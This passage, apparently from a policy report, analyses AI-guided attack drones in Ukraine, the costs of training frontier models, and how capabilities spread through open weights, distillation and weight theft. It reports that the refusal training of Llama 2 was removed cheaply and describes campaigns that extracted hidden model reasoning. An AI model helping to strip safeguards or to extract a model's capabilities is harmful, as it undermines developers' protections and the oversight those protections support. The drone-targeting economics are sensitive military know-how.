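The figures for hit rates are weaker. Azhnyuk says his product raised one brigade's hit rate from 20 to 80 percent, but he sells the product and called the results preliminary. CSIS reports similar hit rates, 10–20 percent without autonomous navigation and 70–80 percent with it, and says drones with it need one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. The two CSIS figures are consistent, but the study drew on interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers, so their agreement doesn't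 confirm either one. Nobody has published a trial in which the same crews flew against the same kinds of target with and without the module.

The closest thing to a common test took place in September. In *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes how seven companies tried out their guidance systems with Brave1, the state's defence technology cluster. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, acquire a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Two hits in three attempts counted as a pass, and six of the seven companies passed.

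A system that hits half the time would pass such a test half the time, so six passes out of seven suggest that most of these systems do better than that. But three attempts are too few to distinguish a system that hits 60 percent of the time from one that hits 90 percent of the time. The ministry doesn't mention jamming, decoys or smoke in the test, and didn't publish results for the same drones under manual control.

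Official totals offer a rough check on the figure for unguided drones. Ukraine produced three million FPV drones in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine*. Its drones made 819,737 successful strikes that year, all confirmed on video, according to defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov's count in Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). That is 27 strikes for every 100 FPV drones produced. The strike count includes reusable bomber drones, which raises the ratio, but some of the FPV drones probably sat in storage or went to training, which lowers it. The ratio makes 10 percent look low for an ordinary FPV drone and 20 percent look plausible.

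### What a hit costs

Guidance pays for itself if it lowers the cost per hit, which is the combined price of the drone and module divided by the hit rate. The Kyiv Independent puts The Fourth Law's vision modules at roughly $70. Amir (2026), in *Price of record-breaking Ukraine AI FPV drone slashed to $500*, describes the Vyriy 15, an FPV drone with built-in guidance that costs about $500. Subtracting $70 gives $430 for a drone without guidance, which is an estimate because the two prices come from different manufacturers.

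| | Hit rate | Price per drone | Drones per hit | Cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without guidance, low estimate | 10% | $430 | 10 | $4,300 |
| Without guidance, high estimate | 20% | $430 | 5 | $2,150 |
| With guidance, half the claimed rate | 40% | $500 | 2.5 | $1,250 |
| With guidance, low estimate | 70% | $500 | 1.4 | $714 |
| With guidance, high estimate | 80% | $500 | 1.25 | $625 |

The module breaks even when the hit rate rises by the same proportion as the price. The price goes up by 16 percent, from $430 to $500, so a hit rate of 20 percent has to reach a little over 23 percent. The required rise is smaller for a more expensive drone, or if the calculation includes the warhead, the battery and the crew's time. So the case for buying the module doesn't depend on the manufacturers' claims. If the hit rate were half what Azhnyuk claims, the cost per hit would still fall by 42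 percent.

A hit doesn't always destroy the target, though. CSIS says these systems are not very precise and that Ukrainian forces expect them to strike within a "reasonable radius". A skilled pilot with a clear picture can aim for a tank's weak spot. At the high estimates in the table, the saving would disappear only if a guided hit destroyed its target less than 30 percent as often as a piloted one. The module also doesn't help a drone that crashes, runs out of battery or loses its link before the pilot can lock on.

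### Why combat footage has become valuable

Ukrainian drones have recorded an enormous amount of the kind of footage that SIPRI found engineers lacked in 2017. The footage becomes useful for training once people have labelled it. Ukrainian developers mostly train small models on small datasets, because these models run on cheap chips and can be retrained quickly. For such a model, a few thousand well-chosen pictures of one vehicle in one kind of terrain may be more useful than a vast general collection.

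According to CSIS, competitors can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but encrypting the onboard software slows them down considerably. The footage used to train that software is even harder to obtain. Ukraine's authorities can select relevant data from the ministry's collection and let companies train their models inside a protected military environment, so the footage need not leave it. Ukraine has also set up the Brave1 Dataroom with Palantir to build AI systems from the country's combat data. Allies have an interest in this data because an army at peace cannot film Russian armour under fire. According to *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026), published by a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, Ukraine was offering its targeting technology to Britain in May 2026.

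Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that most of the footage comes from cheap analogue cameras, which is one reason the models struggle with finer distinctions. Russia is collecting its own footage. The makers of the Lancet, a more expensive Russian attack drone, reportedly retrained its neural networks to target weak points on many types of vehicle. Bondar infers from this that they have extensive pictures of both Ukrainian and Western equipment.

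A new jamming frequency does not affect a guided drone's vision model, but a longer-range jammer can cut the link before the pilot has locked on. Developers have responded by extending the range at which the software recognises a target, from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, according to CSIS. This would move the lock from well inside the zone that Bornyakov described to its edge. Camouflage nets, decoys and unfamiliar vehicles can make the model itself less reliable, and CSIS says it needs continual new data from the front to stay accurate.

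Kronshtadt sells a system for this, Mushtra-E, which automates the whole cycle from collecting images to putting the retrained network back on the drone. It accepts only data from the user's own aircraft, and one version can deploy with units in the field. Neither army has said publicly how quickly accuracy falls without such updates. By the arithmetic above, a $70 module that began with an 80 percent hit rate would still pay for itself until that rate fell to about 23 percent.

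### Commercial chips in Russian drones

The small computers that run these models are largely civilian products. Bondar searched a Ukrainian military intelligence database of parts recovered from Russian weapons and found 705 drone components that could support AI, such as processors, memory and sensors. Companies with headquarters in the United States made about 57 percent of the processors, 69 percent of the memory and 38 percent of the sensors. Chinese companies made less than 9 percent of the total, but since 2022 China has become the main channel through which restricted Western electronics still reach Russia.

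The count covers every processor that could in theory run an AI function, which probably includes many ordinary control chips. The few parts designed to run AI are more informative. Ukrainian specialists found Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for running neural networks on robots and cameras, in both a V2U and a Shahed-136, the long-range attack drone that Russia first obtained from Iran. They also found an older Jetson in a Russian reconnaissance drone. The Molniya's simple tracker probably needs far less computing power than a Jetson provides, so cutting off the supply of Jetsons would hurt the V2U more than the Molniya.

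Ukraine has a similar weakness because China has banned sales of key drone parts and microelectronics to it. Both sides also rely on free software. The Kyiv Independent reports that much of Ukraine's visual AI uses open-source programs such as YOLOv8, a later version of the detector found on the V2U.

### Production, explosives and pilots

The number of hits is the number of drones launched multiplied by the hit rate. A better module can raise the hit rate, but never above 100 percent, while production has no such limit. Ukraine delivered almost 2.5 times as many FPV drones to its forces in 2025 as the year before. At a constant hit rate, that adds about as many hits as raising the rate from 20 to 50 percent would without the extra drones. In the first half of 2026 it contracted for about $8 billion worth of drones, twice as much as a year earlier, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine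 contracted $8 billion in drones this year*. Each drone also needs a warhead, whether or not it carries a vision model.

Russia's experience supports the same conclusion. The first Molniyas reportedly cost about $300 each, against an estimated $50,000 for a Lancet. In the month when Russia launched 2,200 Molniya-2s, it launched only about 400 Lancets. Bondar concludes that simple AI on cheap drones beats small numbers of sophisticated designs. That is an argument against expensive autonomy but not against a $70 module, which hardly slows production and multiplies the effect of every drone that carries it. If guidance does raise the hit rate from 20 to 80 percent, an army needs only a quarter as many drones and explosives for the same number of hits.

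It is less clear whether guidance also reduces the need for skilled crews. CSIS says soldiers can learn to use autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day, far less time than manual flying took to learn. Bondar regards training as the decisive factor in Russia's progress, even though Russian drones increasingly guide themselves. Both can be true because the module takes over the hardest few seconds of steering, while people still have to find the target, reach it and keep the equipment working. In August 2024, Russia set up a unit named Rubicon, whose experienced crews fight and teach drone schools along the front. Ukrainian units noticed abrupt changes in Russian tactics. Rubicon's crews went after the antennas and satellite terminals that Ukrainian pilots need to get a drone close enough to lock on to a target.

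## Who can train an advanced model?

An engineer with one good graphics card can train the kind of detector used to steer a drone over the last 500 metres to its target. The large language models that staff officers use are trained on clusters of tens of thousands of chips, which only a few companies own or rent. The basic methods for both are public, so who can train them depends mostly on hardware and money.

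Training a large model takes chips, electricity, data, skilled people and money. Chips are the scarcest. One company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all of the specialised AI chips, and demand still exceeds supply, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that estimates how much computing power exists and who uses it.

Electricity is a growing problem too, though more for the United States than for China. xAI's Colossus, the largest known AI cluster in March 2025, needed about 300 megawatts for its 200,000 chips, as much power as 250,000 households use. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues project in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) that the leading cluster of 2030 will need nine gigawatts, and they expect power to be the main limit on further growth. Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the Army Cyber Institute writes for West Point's Modern War Institute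 that China has more than twice America's generating capacity and is adding capacity 15 times as fast.

China does not seem short of skilled people either. Dotterrer reports that the share of top AI researchers working at US institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent between 2019 and 2022, while China's share rose from 11 to 28 percent. The Chinese company DeepSeek startled its American rivals with its R1 model in January 2025, and almost half of the roughly 200 researchers credited on it had studied only in China. Data is the easiest input to find for a general model, but often the hardest for a military detector.

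### How long a training run takes

The duration of a run follows from a simple formula:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its rated speed that a chip delivers. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Nvidia's H100, the usual yardstick, is rated at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so at 40 percent utilisation it delivers about 4 × 10¹⁴.

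The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, by Epoch AI's estimate. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would need about 145 days for the run. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need about four years.

Nobody would start a four-year run, because waiting first would produce the model sooner. Dotterrer estimates that algorithms improve by roughly a factor of three a year, so a developer who waited a year could train an equally good model with a third of the operations. On the same 10,000 chips, that would take about 16 months, and the model would be ready in 28 months instead of 48. If algorithms keep improving at that rate, any run longer than about 11 months would finish sooner if the developer postponed it. Epoch AI puts the limit at about nine months. Developers therefore can't make up for a shortage of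 chips by training for longer than that. Training runs for frontier language models have been getting 1.4 times longer each year and should reach the nine-month limit around 2027. After that, developers can only scale up by using more or better chips, which favours those with the most money.

The 40 percent utilisation is optimistic. Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, or about 10¹⁴ a second per chip, a third of the A100's rated speed. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35 percent utilisation for the main phase of training. At those rates, the run on 100,000 chips would take 167 to 390 days.

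### What a training run costs

Cost depends on chip-hours, so spreading a training run over more chips does not change it. The Grok 4-sized run takes about 350 million chip-hours at 40 percent utilisation. Denain and Wu assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, so the run costs between $520 million and $1 billion. At 15 percent utilisation, the upper estimate rises to $2.8 billion.

The final training run is only a small part of what a developer spends. The developer first runs smaller experiments, produces synthetic data and trains models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024, and 12.3 and 22.6 percent at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, respectively, over slightly different periods. If those proportions held for a run of Grok 4's size, the full bill would be between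 $2 billion and $11 billion.

A company that follows others should be able to skip many of the experiments, because it knows what has worked. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this but Z.ai's isn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. The difference in total spending is clearer. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this kind of compute in 2024, while MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million in a year, so a company can develop serious models on a few percent of the leader's budget.

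Keeping up with the leaders has become much more expensive since. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That includes serving customers, which competes with training for the same chips. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ operations would take at least 200,000 chips. The formula above gives the same number for a 145-day run. He thought it would have been "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI to tie up around half its chips for three months. By the end of 2025, 200,000 H100s would have been only about a ninth of OpenAI's capacity.

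### Who has the chips

Pilz and colleagues catalogued some 500 AI clusters and found about 75 percent of their computing power in the United States and 15 percent in China. Britain, Germany and Japan, once strong in supercomputing, had marginal shares. The catalogue covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's capacity, and China discloses little, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures in Epoch AI's data as lower bounds. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records instead and reports that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The two methods have different gaps but give similar results.

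Companies own most of this hardware. Their share of the catalogued computing power rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from firms like these.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the leading developers were using at that point, in H100-equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, 0.6 million. The ranges are wide, with DeepMind's running from 1 million to 2.5 million. The institute estimates that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents make up about a third of China's compute, which implies that the whole country had around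 2 million, little more than OpenAI alone.

China can still train very large models. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, draws 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. If the whole site worked on one run at the effective speed above, it could match Grok 4's training compute in about six months. It would probably take longer, because the software for Chinese chips is, according to Epoch AI, bug-prone and poorly documented. The site has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which could do the same run in under two weeks.

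### How many developers have passed each level

By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, roughly half the compute used for GPT-4. Seven of their twelve developers were American, three were Chinese (ByteDance, Huawei and Zhipu, now Z.ai), one was French (Mistral) and one was Saudi (the oil company Aramco).

Only two models on the list were above 10²⁶, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10²⁶. Many developers publish nothing about their training, and for some models Epoch AI inferred the compute from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models may have passed 10²⁵.

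These levels matter partly because governments use them in rules. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ operations to identify models that may pose systemic risks, and President Biden's 2023 executive order used 10²⁶. More developers will pass both thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028.

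### Why a given capability gets cheaper

Developers pay less each year for the same capability because hardware and algorithms both improve. The chips used for machine learning doubled their operations per dollar about every two years between 2006 and 2021, a gain of about 40 percent a year. Switching to less precise number formats, which let a chip do more calculations at once, gave a further gain of up to tenfold. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed. In image recognition, that number halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a factor of 2.5 a year.

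Multiplied together, the two gains come to a factor of about 3.5 a year. The cost of one standard task fell at a similar rate. Training a model to recognise images with 93 percent accuracy on a public test set cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of nearly 3.8 a year. For language models, Dotterrer's factor of three for algorithms and the 40 percent gain for hardware multiply to about 4.2 a year.

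Estimates of the cost of using a finished model vary far more. Epoch AI finds that the cost of a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. These figures cover the use of models, so they are little help in judging who can afford to train one.

If the computation needed to match GPT-4 fell by a factor of three each year, a developer could match it three years after its release with about 8 × 10²³ operations. That would take 1,000 H100s 23 days, at a rental cost of roughly $1 million. This extrapolation leaves out the cost of experiments and staff, and it assumes that the developer knows the improved methods, some of which companies keep secret.

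### Why the richest developers still get there first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that cheaper training helps everyone at once and so leaves the order of developers unchanged. In their model, hardware determines how many operations a given sum buys, and algorithms determine how much performance those operations produce. Both improve over time, so each year a given level of performance requires less money (the access effect) and a given budget buys more performance (the performance effect).

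Suppose a new capability costs $400 million in training compute today and efficiency improves fourfold a year. In two years, a developer will be able to train a model with that capability for $25 million. By then, a developer that still spends $400 million will be able to train a model that would cost $6.4 billion today. In this example the larger developer's budget stays sixteen times the smaller one's, but in practice the leaders have raised their spending faster than others, which widens the gap.

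Events since 2023 fit the argument reasonably well. Epoch AI lists a dozen developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and over roughly the same period the largest known training run grew about 22-fold, from GPT-4 to Grok-3. But the list records compute, not capability, and investors also put a lot of money into AI in those years, so the list can't show how much of the spread to more developers came from falling costs.

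The argument is weakest where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget adds almost nothing. If a detector already recognises nearly every tank in its field of view, a richer army can do little better, at least until the enemy changes its camouflage. Pilz, Heim and Brown also point out that a small lead can bring outsized rewards in direct competition, and this is often true of combat.

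If they are right, dangerous capabilities will appear first in the models of a few large companies and spread later. A government could then focus its oversight on those companies, and the companies could use the delay to prepare defences, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. The delay helps much less where attack is far easier than defence, which the three fear may be true of biotechnology. It also shrinks when a developer releases its model's weights or someone steals them.

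### Who can train what

The table applies the formula and Denain and Wu's rental prices to four model sizes, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The rent covers only the final training run.

| Model | Operations | Chips for a 100-day run | Rent | Who has the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known run | 5 × 10²⁶ | 145,000 | $520 million–$1 billion | A few US companies, probably the largest Chinese ones |
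| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 2,900 | $10–21 million | Middle powers and many large companies |
| GPT-4's 2023 performance, with later methods | About 8 × 10²³ | 230 | About $1 million | Well-funded start-ups and research institutes |
| Small object detector | About 5 × 10¹⁷ | One chip for 20 minutes | About $1 | Anyone with labelled pictures |

The US government depends on American companies for the largest models, though that could change. One of the 100-megawatt centres planned for the Pentagon's "AI Arsenal" could hold about 67,000 H100s if each used as much power as those in Colossus, enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about seven months. A middle power could easily afford the second row, and a rich one could pay for the first. It would still have to obtain the chips and attract engineers who have run a cluster of that size, or rent capacity abroad from a company that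 another government can pressure.

An armed group or a criminal gang with a few million dollars could in principle pay for the training in the third row. It would also need experienced engineers and a cloud provider willing to rent it hundreds of chips for months. Downloading a released model requires neither, so such a group has little reason to train its own.

The last row is a rough estimate for training a detector on 5,000 pictures, each shown 300 times. This takes about a billionth as many operations as the largest run, and an ordinary gaming computer could finish it within a day. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) use cases like this to argue that American policy wrongly treats training compute as a measure of danger. They note that Ukraine's drone models have about a thousandth as many weights as the smallest language models and run on computers with a fourteenth of the power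 of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip.

Their criticism is convincing for weapons that need to recognise a few kinds of object, but less so for planning, intelligence analysis or hacking, where broad ability matters and large models have a clear advantage. Gupta and Reddie also describe Zhousidun, a Chinese data set for training a detector to find the radars and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

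## How do advanced models reach those who cannot train them?

Armed forces, armed groups and criminal gangs that will never train a large language model from scratch can download an open-weight one, train a weaker model on a closed model's answers, steal its weights, or pay somebody for access. In *The Great AI Game*, an analysis for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, Späth (2026) argues that countries other than the United States and China can get all the AI they need for strategic purposes in these ways, because open models have regularly caught up with the frontier within months, a pattern he calls the "rubber-band dynamic". He thinks whether it lasts depends on a contest between the firms that protect their best models and those that try to copy them.

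### Downloading open weights

Dotterrer, writing for the Modern War Institute, says open-weight models are three months behind the best closed ones. The figure seems to come from Epoch AI, which compared scores in late 2025 on an index that combines many tests. A year earlier, Epoch AI had estimated the lag at about a year. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated four to eight months in December 2025.

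*The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent on the Arena leaderboard, down from 17 percent in 2023. Arena asks people to choose between two anonymous answers and scores the models much as chess federations rate players. Leading models have around 1,500 points, so a 2.7 percent lead is about 40 points, and the American model would win roughly 56 percent of direct comparisons. However, voters mostly judge short answers to everyday questions, so two models with similar scores can still differ a great deal on a programming job that takes hours.

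These estimates also measure the lag from the date a developer releases a closed model to the public. Anthropic doesn't offer its Mythos models to the general public, so open-weight models are further behind the best existing models than they are behind the best publicly available ones.

### Copying a model with a trillion weights

If a developer releases a model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, the file takes up about one terabyte and fits on an ordinary portable drive. Downloading it takes a little over 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second, or about 22 hours on a 100-megabit home connection.

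Running the model is harder because the chips have to hold all the weights in their own fast memory. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 13 chips. The chips also need room for the text they are working on, and manufacturers usually sell them in servers of eight, so in practice the recipient needs two servers, or 16 chips in total. One server of eight H200s, with 141 gigabytes each, would just be enough. Storing each weight in half a byte reduces accuracy somewhat but shrinks the file to 500 gigabytes, which fits on a single H100 server.

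Renting 16 H100s costs $24 to $48 an hour at the prices Denain and Wu assume, or roughly $210,000 to $420,000 for a year of continuous use. By the rule of thumb of two operations per weight per token, the chips could process at most about 280 million tokens a day. That is plenty for a staff of a few hundred people, but only about 1.4 percent of what the Pentagon used on its peak day during the Iran war. Many large models use only part of their weights for each token, which raises the output, but slow memory tends to lower it.

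Dotterrer also reports that frontier capabilities reach consumer hardware within a year. This happens because developers train newer, smaller models that match last year's large ones. The trillion-weight file itself does not fit on a good gaming card, which has only 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory and holds perhaps 40 to 55 billion weights at half a byte each.

A developer cannot take back a model that thousands of people have copied. In March 2023 Meta's LLaMA model, which the company had given only to approved researchers, leaked onto the internet. Within weeks, volunteers had produced versions that followed instructions, handled images or ran on weaker hardware. If a developer later corrects a fault in a copied model, the correction reaches only the users who choose to install it.

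Someone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. Developers of closed models train them to refuse certain requests, and many also filter inputs and outputs on their own servers. Anyone who runs the weights on their own computer can leave out the filters, and further training can undo the refusals. Simon Lermen and two colleagues reported in 2023 that they had undone the refusal training of the largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder for a user to reverse, but it works poorly for an ability like programming, which most customers want and attackers can abuse.

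### How distillation works

In distillation, a "student" model learns to predict what a stronger "teacher" model would write, instead of what people wrote. At each position in the text, the student's error is

loss = −Σ p(token) × log q(token)

where p is the teacher's probability for each possible next token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The loss is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

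A company that owns both the teacher and the student model can see all the teacher's probabilities, for instance that it gave "truck" the highest probability and "van" one almost as high. A customer of a closed model usually sees only the finished text. The student must then be trained as if the token the teacher chose had probability 1 and every other token had probability 0. Each token carries less information this way, so the student needs more of them.

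The most valuable text for training a student model is the reasoning that current models produce before they answer. The answer to an engineering question may be one number, while the steps behind it run to thousands of tokens. A student trained on those steps can learn a method that works on other problems. Developers therefore hide the reasoning or show only a summary, and most of the campaigns that Anthropic and OpenAI have reported included attempts to extract it.

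The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026, describes a small-scale example of training one model on another's answers. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them, and put together 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to improve Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion weights from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that this appeals to developers short of computing power because they can train on the answer to one expensive query repeatedly.

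The student model was already capable before the researchers trained it on another model's output. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model does, and it doesn't remove the need for advanced chips. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and concluded that the use of American models' output for training had spread from universities into industry. Beijing encourages distillation as a way to put cheap models into factories, but the documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American ones.

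### 151 million exchanges with Claude

Researchers can openly buy a few thousand answers from a model, but illicit distillation happens on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines it as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's capabilities and replicate them in another model without permission. The company attributes such campaigns to seven Chinese developers since February 2026 and gives the number of exchanges for five of them. An exchange is one request and its answer, and the daily averages are calculated from these counts.

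| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The totals count different activities, and an exchange isn't necessarily a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over one ten-day stretch to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also had Claude help build its training software. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, while saving exchanges for training. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests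 this way in one ten-day period.

Even so, Alibaba's total is very large for this purpose. If the average answer were 2,000 tokens long, 151 million exchanges would contain about 300 billion tokens. That is thousands of times more than the Shanghai researchers had, but about 2 percent of the 15 trillion tokens a developer might use for a model's basic training, so it could not replace that stage. At an assumed price of $25 per million tokens, the answers would cost about $7.5 million, less than renting the computers for a single training run at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

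Anthropic's earlier figures are a limited check on its later ones. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* reports that Anthropic told two US senators in a letter of 10 June that Alibaba had made 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That leaves at least 122 million for the next eight weeks, or about 2.2 million a day, which is compatible with the peak of nearly 3 million a day that Anthropic reported in September. Either Alibaba's traffic rose sharply after the letter, or Anthropic later traced more accounts to the company. Both figures come from Anthropic, so their agreement shows only that the company has been consistent.

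OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes attempts since early July to extract hidden reasoning from its models. OpenAI says the operators did not break its encryption or get into a database. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI logged 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users and linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the effort. It didn't say how many attempts worked. Independent researchers had tested the weakness in early July and recovered hidden reasoning from models made by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, until the companies changed their systems. Their test supports the companies' claim that hidden reasoning could be extracted, but it is not evidence of who took it.

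### What the accused companies reply

Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September accusations, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to Bloomberg, whose story NDTV Profit ran as *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry had already said there was "no factual or legal basis" for accusations of industrial-scale distillation. In June, Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the state newspaper Global Times. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company that Anthropic has since accused too. Tian called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and described distillation as a common industry technique.

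In July, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 model impressed the industry, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of "stealing proprietary US technology". *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied by pointing out that Anthropic's Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS," he wrote sarcastically. That is a good answer to the charge that K3 is a copy of Fable 5, but it does not cover the older Opus models, which had been on sale for longer and which Anthropic says the Chinese campaigns targeted.

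Several AI experts whom Shen quotes objected to the word "theft", since nobody holds a copyright in a model's output. Distillation is not illegal, Reuters notes, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. Anthropic is also poorly placed to complain about copying in general, because music publishers are suing it for training Claude on song lyrics without a licence, which it defends as fair use. It has a stronger complaint about how the Chinese developers gained access to its models, because using false identities and stolen credit cards is fraud whatever the legal status of the output.

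DonanımHaber's *Anthropic’ten Çinli AI şirketlerine ağır suçlama* reports that three US agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies in September of systematically collecting the output of American models, probably with Beijing's knowledge. China rejected the accusation. But NDTV Profit's *China Probes AI Startups DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Claude Data Routing, Breaches* reports, relying on a story in The Information, that China has opened investigations into DeepSeek and Moonshot over user data that went to Claude. If that is right, Chinese regulators take at least the rerouting of user data seriously.

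### How much of China's progress comes from distillation?

A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Elbaum calls distillation a major driver. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, and also credited advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

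Anthropic found in its own research that distillation can bring large gains in coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, though the company gives no figures. Jacob Klein, its head of threat research, said that Anthropic had used some of its own models to improve others through distillation. The Chinese developers apparently maintained thousands of fraudulent accounts for months, which suggests that they considered the data valuable.

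However, training on another model's answers requires a base model capable of learning from them, and building one takes chips and skilled people, both of which China has. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who depend too much on this method would end up waiting for breakthroughs by others. Training the same base model with and without the harvested text would directly measure how much the text contributes, but the accused developers have little reason to publish such an experiment.

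Anthropic's countermeasures may provide a cruder test of whether distillation is the main reason for China's progress. The company said early evidence suggested its new safeguards had cut the data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 percent, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*. If distillation were the main reason, and Chinese developers had no substitute for Claude, their next models should fall further behind. But they may have found one. The Information reported in October, citing people with direct knowledge, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and relied heavily on it for their latest models. No one has published logs or training data that support the report, and neither the two companies nor OpenAI had confirmed it.

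Anthropic found that a model distilled from a frontier model can help with dangerous biological or cyber work even if the harvested text contains little on those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. It says that Claude's safeguards do not carry over. This is true of the filters on Anthropic's servers, but a distilled model could learn to refuse from the original model's refusals, though only if its developer leaves them in the training text.

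### Stolen weights

Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the whole model, which distillation does not. The standard study of weight theft is *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by RAND, an American research organisation with close ties to the US government. Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav, Ajay Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack a developer and sorted attackers into five classes by the resources they can put into one operation.

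| Attackers | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| Professional opportunists | One | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| Criminal syndicates and insiders | About 10 | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| Leading state agencies, routine operation | About 100 | A year | Up to $10 million |
| Leading state agencies, top priority | About 1,000 | Years | Up to $1 billion |

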